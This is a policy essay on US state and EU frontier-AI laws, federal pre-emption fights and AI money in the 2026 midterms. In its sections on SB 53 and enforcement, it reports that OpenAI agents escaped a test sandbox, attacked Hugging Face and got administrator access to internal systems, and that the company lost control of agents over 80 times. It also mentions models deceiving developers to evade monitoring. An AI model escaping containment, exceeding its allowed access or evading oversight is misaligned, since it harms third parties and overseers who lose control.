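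In both waves, the government response also depended heavily on who held office. Sunak and Biden were willing to act on warnings about a future danger. Trump wanted as little regulation as possible, and he went as far as a voluntary accord only after a model with obvious uses for hackers appeared and break-ins followed. Alarm was stronger in 2026 than in 2023 but produced weaker obligations, which is hard to explain by the strength of public feeling alone.

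## Frontier AI statutes in American states and the European Union

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, but three American states and the European Union have made laws that bind frontier AI companies. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will follow in January 2027. Governors had signed all three before the public heard about the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, so the alarm of that summer can't have caused them. The state laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California's legislature had earlier passed a much stronger bill.

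### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes what the final version would have required of developers:

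- a safety plan and cybersecurity protections before they trained a model
- the ability to shut the model down completely
- tests of whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and a ban on releasing it if the risk was unreasonable
- an outside auditor to check that they complied

Companies that rent out computing power would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train such a model. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a model caused death, injury, theft, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30 per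 cent for a repeat offence.

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose and campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. The first is the lobbying arm of the charity that published the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023, and the bill was before the legislature within nine months of that statement. Senator Scott Wiener's office also lists Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as supporters in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

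Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Meta and Google also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He also wanted the rules to rest on more evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act.

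Wiener complained that the message criticised his bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's later decisions support that complaint. The law Newsom signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves out even more small developers. Business groups objected to this, pointing to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. The two bills differed mainly in how much they demanded of the companies they covered.

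### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from an expert working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

The group reported in June 2025. It recommended that companies disclose more about their models' risks and report dangerous incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also stressed independent evaluation. One of its arguments was that AI companies know more about their own products than anyone else does, as tobacco companies did when they hid their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer.

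Wiener built SB 53 on these recommendations. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned, joined by the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic supported the bill. Because Newsom had commissioned the report, vetoing a bill based on it would have been awkward. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the bill became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Newsom's veto of SB 1047. No AI disaster had happened in between, but Wiener and the sponsors had come back with a proposal the governor could accept.

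SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Companies above the revenue threshold must:

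1. Publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
2. Publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.
3. Send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.
4. Report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
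5. Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish them for doing so.

The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't set a standard for any of them. The committee calls it "a very light-touch approach".

### What California gave up

SB 53 has no ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, no shutdown requirement, no state board and no duties for companies that rent out computing power. Its penalties have nothing to do with the cost of training. Legislators also weakened SB 53 itself in response to opponents. According to the committee, they:

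- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- stopped protecting contractors, such as outside testers, who report dangers
- allowed companies to keep risk assessments of internal models from the public
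- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm

The last of these changes became important ten months later. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to tell California about the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was not catastrophic. Even when nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Whether the exemption applied is less clear than KQED suggests, since OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive. But even if it did not apply, the state would have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

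OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August, ten days before the legislature's session ended for the year, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements.

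*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company who thinks such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from newcomers. For now that risk is limited, because a newcomer with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53. But OpenAI's motives do resemble DuPont's, because it was already paying for expensive safeguards after the attack and a stricter law would make its largest rivals pay for them too.

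### New York and Illinois

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, after a campaign by Assembly member Alex Bores, who co-wrote it. The version they passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on condition that the legislature amend it, and legislators passed the agreed changes in early 2026. The changes removed the ban on release and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law now applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, rather than those that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. An earlier version of the bill protected whistleblowers, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)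 notes that the final one has no such provision.

Hochul's version was weaker in some respects, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California does. The amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. By November 2026 New York had opened registration for the companies the law covers.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out its requirement for a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules on the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Companies must also give their directors and officers a quarterly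 summary of what employees have reported.

The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework, or what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls the companies' "own standards". An auditor could therefore pass a company that carefully follows a weak plan. But the auditors could also come to defend the law, an effect known as policy feedback. Neither California's law nor New York's creates a similar group.

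OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups objected. The companies may have expected rules in a few large states to end up applying nationally. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing ceremony.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

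The European Union's AI Act began as a law about how people use AI. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing among job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The Future of Life Institute and other groups spent the next two years arguing that this was a serious gap.

National governments added some duties for general-purpose AI to their draft of the EU's AI Act in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though they had been working on the text for a year. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter with their own letter promising rules for very powerful AI, and the draft that Parliament adopted in June contained them. This episode fits Kingdon's theory well, because campaigners had identified the gap before the alarm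 began, and a suitable law was already being negotiated when it did.

The duties nearly disappeared again that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Under the compromise negotiators reached in December 2023, every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, secure them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

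The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because at least 10,000 businesses use it, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the thresholds miss. These powers address Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models much better than SB 53 does.

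These duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Companies that don't sign the code are still bound by the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### What the simplification package delayed

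Companies were due to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026, but the technical standards meant to explain how were late, and many businesses said the act was too burdensome. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the national governments agreed on new dates.

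| AI Act duties | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products that have their own safety laws | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The part of the act most relevant to catastrophic risk survived its first serious challenge, while the part about everyday harms was delayed by a year or more. One likely reason is that the high-risk rules affect thousands of European companies, including many that only buy AI from others. The heavier duties on general-purpose models affect a handful of companies, most of them American, which have less support among European governments. These duties were also already in force when the Commission proposed the package, so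 companies had spent money on complying.

### The four laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act, models with systemic risk) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Makers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
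| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | Attorney general | European Commission |
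| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, while a $1 million state fine would be less than it takes in every 15 minutes.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by launching GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rejected the accusation, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports. A company that ignores its own framework can now violate SB 53, whereas a year earlier it would only have broken a promise. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law.

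California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance provision that dates from 1872. It does not cite SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that agents got administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI wants to amend SB 53 to define serious incidents as attacks on other organisations, which might not cover that episode.

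He is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalty is far below SB 53's maximum, but California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, so the total could be large. The court orders matter more because the older laws could let a judge control how OpenAI runs its tests, whereas SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a company.

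SB 53 might still come into the case, because the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies and the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on violations of other statutes. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta says the company stonewalled him.

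Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business, under the same law. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their evidence includes the companies' own alarming statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". The groups face a harder task than Bonta because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves.

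The legislators behind the three state laws also responded to the Hugging Face attack by asking AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, made the request on 4 September, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener had warned that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". His request for a voluntary pact two years later suggests that SB 53 could do little about the attack.

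### Whether disclosure is enough

SB 53 does not forbid a company from releasing a model that it finds could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company would have to publish a summary of the risk. If its framework required it to stop, it would have to either do so or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. This is a realistic worry, since a Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in some circumstances. New York and Illinois don't forbid such a release either, though SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have.

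The European Union is the exception, because the Commission can order companies to restrict or withdraw a model and fine those that refuse. The effect of this power depends on whether the Commission is willing to use it against American companies, which CeSIA's head doubts. It also covers only what companies sell in Europe, so a company could keep using a dangerous model in its own laboratories elsewhere.

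Supporters of the state laws see them as a first step. Anthropic told California's legislators that companies might otherwise cut back their safety work to compete, and that SB 53 would hold them all to practices that many already followed. Wiener told KQED that the law was "meaningful and impactful" but that the work was not finished. The best evidence for this view is that less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois copied much of it and added the audits that California had removed. Disclosure also lets outsiders check what companies do against what they have said. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule because OpenAI had written the rule down, and Bonta's claim that OpenAI deceived people depends on what it had told them about its safeguards.

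Like SB 53, the Montreal Protocol started with a modest requirement, but it gave governments a quick way to tighten the schedule. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and companies would have another chance to lobby against them. The committee expected that more efficient training would let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power. If the legislature is slow to respond, SB 53 could cover a smaller share of dangerous models each year.

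The public has so far learned little from SB 53 about how often AI systems escape control. OpenAI admitted to Bonta that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he learned this through an investigation that used subpoenas. According to Xinhua's account of his complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary of incident reports by January 2027. The summary will not name the companies and need not include incidents outside the law's narrow definition.

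These laws would be a reasonable foundation if there were a decade to build on them, but Illinois's auditors don't start work until 2028, and Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive before then.

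## The fight over federal pre-emption and the 2026 elections

Congress could override the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. Republican leaders began trying to pass one in the spring of 2025, but every attempt had failed as of December 2026. AI companies and their investors put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections, some to elect candidates who would override state laws and some to elect candidates who want stricter ones.

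### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it.

Senators were using reconciliation, which is meant for taxes and spending, so Ted Cruz of Texas turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected, partly because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted such laws and child safety laws, but she withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

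The lopsided vote to delete the moratorium made the opposition look stronger than it was. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, and Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote to keep it once they expected to lose, and Republicans were trying again within five months.

### An order instead of a law

In November 2025 Republicans were circulating new language to stop states enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which few members dare to oppose, and Trump supported this. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the language, and in early December the leaders left it out of the bill.

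Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly. Its two main tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), are a task force, set up by the attorney general, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the loss of some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law and told them to leave state child safety laws alone, which removed one of Blackburn's objections.

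The order did not deter every state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He made a point of criticising the AI industry's political spending, and in June 2026 he won his primary for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

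Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI law, which was mainly about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the retreat, but businesses had lobbied against the original law since 2024, Polis had signed it with misgivings, and legislators had already postponed it once.

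The administration also tried a legal argument in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts sometimes strike down state laws on these grounds, even when Congress never said it meant to override them. But a policy statement is only the agency's opinion, and EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's argument had produced a ruling against a state AI law.

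### Who blocked pre-emption

The moratorium's opponents in 2025 had little in common. Almost all Democrats in Congress opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties, who objected to Washington taking away their states' powers. Conservative populists such as Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon opposed it because they distrusted large technology companies. Child safety groups, musicians and unions each had laws they wanted to keep or pass. AI safety organisations made up little of the coalition, and fear of extinction played little part in the argument.

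State officials were probably the most valuable members of the coalition against pre-emption, because they would have defended their powers on any subject. They also had offices, staff and access to senators from their own party. Every state that passed an AI law gave its own legislators and attorney general a reason to fight pre-emption, which is an unusual kind of policy feedback.

The coalition could stop a bill without agreeing on anything else, as Leicht predicted would happen with issues that become prominent. The moratorium made this easier because it would have suspended laws without replacing them. A federal standard is much harder to agree on because someone has to decide what it contains.

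In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced an audit every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. An AI safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

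The Hugging Face attack made Congress more willing to regulate, but *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) warned in September that lawmakers might not act quickly. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay that month's recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but Congress passed none.

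Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and set terms for their own purchases.

After the November elections Trahan proposed a weaker "floor preemption", under which the federal law would only set a minimum. If it gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. This would suit most of the coalition that blocked the moratorium, but it would not give companies the single set of national rules they want. It could also cause disputes over what counts as more protective, for example when a state is stricter than Congress on audits but looser on reporting.

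### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future is the larger of the two networks funded by AI money. It wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

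Its founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake raised a huge sum, spent some of it on defeating candidates who wanted strict rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. This approach is mainly meant to deter critics. Politicians who see one critic lose after millions of dollars of attack advertisements may keep quiet without the group having to spend anything on them.

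Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it a few months after Leading the Future was founded, and Anthropic is its best-known backer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit in the network but barred any spending of the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Even with that restriction, a company's gift for lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns.

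Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so that it can support allies in either party without offending their colleagues. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future was created because Anthropic had begun supporting state AI laws.

Leading the Future provoked more opposition. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began donating because he feared a repeat of 2024, when crypto money influenced what most candidates said about regulation. He has given to both parties. Technology workers backed another group, Guardrails Alliance, which raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and a related non-profit. The group annoyed some Democrats by opposing members of their party.

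### New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against its main target, Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) puts the spending for Bores at $19 million because she includes other groups that want AI regulation.

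Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to pause data centre construction. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. He has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future wasted its money if it wanted to keep supporters of AI laws out of Congress. Whether it succeeded in making an example of Bores is harder to judge. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, says that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had $19 million of help, which could have raised his support without any backlash. Lasher was the favourite from the start, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting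 him. Because the primary had three large sources of money, its result can't show what any one of them achieved.

Leading the Future changed its behaviour. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network received no new donations between July and September. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and another large donor, the investor Ron Conway, reportedly regretted giving anything. The network put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

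### The November results

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. By the next morning they had gained more than two dozen seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, including their first Senate victory in Kansas since 1932.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a close general-election race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes this as the network's only competitive race that night.

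Most of the Democrats that Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Tomorrow Together, a newer group that announced $4 million of spending and attacked Republicans over AI in close races, won all six races where it spent money (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #85*).

Estimates of how much AI groups spent differ because trackers count different things. Transformer, the publication Hashim writes for, counts super PACs that focus on AI and sorts them into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Tech Influence Watch, run by the writer Molly White, also counts cryptocurrency money, which makes some of its totals much larger, for example on its election-night page, *Election results*.

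| Total | Source | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan | AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate seats, over the whole election cycle |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First only, in primaries only |
| Over $50 million | Transformer, cited by Rogelberg | AI super PACs on both sides, up to late June |
| $48 million | Curi | Groups and individual donors who favour AI safety, up to mid-October |
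| $112 million | White | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together, in the general election only |

Transformer's June figure is made up of $22 million from groups that favour faster development and nearly $28 million from groups that favour safety. Advocates of regulation were outspending their opponents by the summer, which supports Leicht's view that they are not poor outsiders. The comparison leaves out lobbying and money for other causes, such as the $25 million that Brockman gave in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump.

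Access to the president may have helped the industry more than its spending on Congress did. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites a report that Zuckerberg started the discussions that led to the White House accord in September and circulated language that ended up in it. The accord left the companies' safeguards voluntary. Nobody has shown that a donation bought the access.

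### The wave and the money

Democrats would probably have done well even if no AI group had spent money. Trump was unpopular, and voters were angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran. A Republican backed by Leading the Future could have lost for those reasons alone. Republicans also lost Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, so Graham's defeat in South Carolina is weak evidence that AI money hurt her.

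The same caution applies to Tomorrow Together's six victories. If each candidate it favoured already had an 85 per cent chance of winning in such a good year for Democrats, and the races were independent, the group would win all six about 38 per cent of the time even if its advertisements had no effect. The races were not independent, because a national swing helps all of a party's candidates at once, and this makes a perfect record even less surprising.

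In an early count in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats were "AI boosters" on the magazine's scorecard of votes and public statements. Newsweek does not compare them with Republicans in similar districts who kept their seats, which would be more useful. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too, even if their stance on AI had no effect on the result.

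Newsweek also found that the parties' average positions were close on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. The only clear difference was over data centres, which Republicans were much more likely to support. A voter worried about losing control of AI therefore had little reason to choose one party over the other, unless the candidates in her district disagreed.

Polls about what mattered to voters seem to contradict each other. In one, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) used a similar finding to explain the results. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

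Both results can be right, because a respondent can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Even in the poll with the 56 per cent figure, more people cited corruption, the cost of living or the war than AI. In June, the Democratic research firm Blue Rose found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39. Voters still cared much less about AI than about ordinary economic worries.

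Combining AI with data centres also makes the 56 per cent hard to interpret. A person may care about a planned building near her house, her electricity bill or her job without ever having thought about superintelligence. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, told the audience at the event Mills covered that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI, but felt that the world was changing too fast for them to control.

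The case that AI mattered in particular places is stronger. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped Democrats win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all taken hard lines on data centres. But these candidates also talked about prices and corruption, so their victories don't isolate the effect of the data-centre issue either.

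Politicians may draw their own conclusions before researchers can separate these effects. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, said before the election that the test would be whether people clearly saw AI money as a central reason candidates lost. By that standard, even a mistaken belief that AI money cost Graham her seat would help Guardrails Alliance. Fairshake's approach depended on candidates fearing its money, and after Bores's near miss and Graham's defeat, candidates have less reason to fear Leading the Future's money. In October even Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

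### What the winners have promised

Hashim expects Democrats to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He thinks it could include tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and would override fewer state laws. His evidence is that Democrats have repeatedly called AI a priority and some mentioned it in their victory speeches.

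Few of them have committed to anything that specific. Franzen sees "no single Democratic AI mandate" in the results. Lasher wants strong federal rules, and Trahan wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. During the campaign Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, went much further and called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. Other Democrats talked mainly about data centres, but a law about where companies may build them would do little to make AI models safer. Support in Congress can also be shallow, as the House's 1983 vote for a nuclear freeze showed.

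A new law would also need Republican votes. On election night Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, and would then need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Leading the Future likewise says that anyone serious about AI safety should build a broad coalition, because a bill needs 60 votes. An ordinary bill to override state laws would need 60 votes too, so if neither side can reach that number, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force.

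Trump could veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding him would take two thirds of both houses, which means at least 11 Republican senators even on Hashim's projection. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill because Trump hates losing and will blame the advisers who brought him close to the AI industry. That is possible, and Trump changed course once in 2026, after Mythos. But he would have to accept state laws that he has spent a year trying to block.

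## Local campaigns against data centres

By the spring of 2026, Americans in 49 states had formed 833 groups to oppose data centres, about twice as many groups as at the end of 2025 (Stan 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). This is the largest popular movement related to AI, though most of its members want to stop a particular data centre from being built rather than prevent an AI catastrophe. AI companies need data centres, so the campaigns could slow AI development whatever the campaigners' motives.

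### What people object to

Electricity bills are a large part of local opposition to data centres. When a utility builds power lines and plants to serve a data centre, the state's utility commission decides how to divide the cost among customers, and households may end up paying some of it. One resident who opposed a 250-megawatt project in North Carolina thought the bill would go "to the people, the consumers of the utility" (Fortune, 2026).

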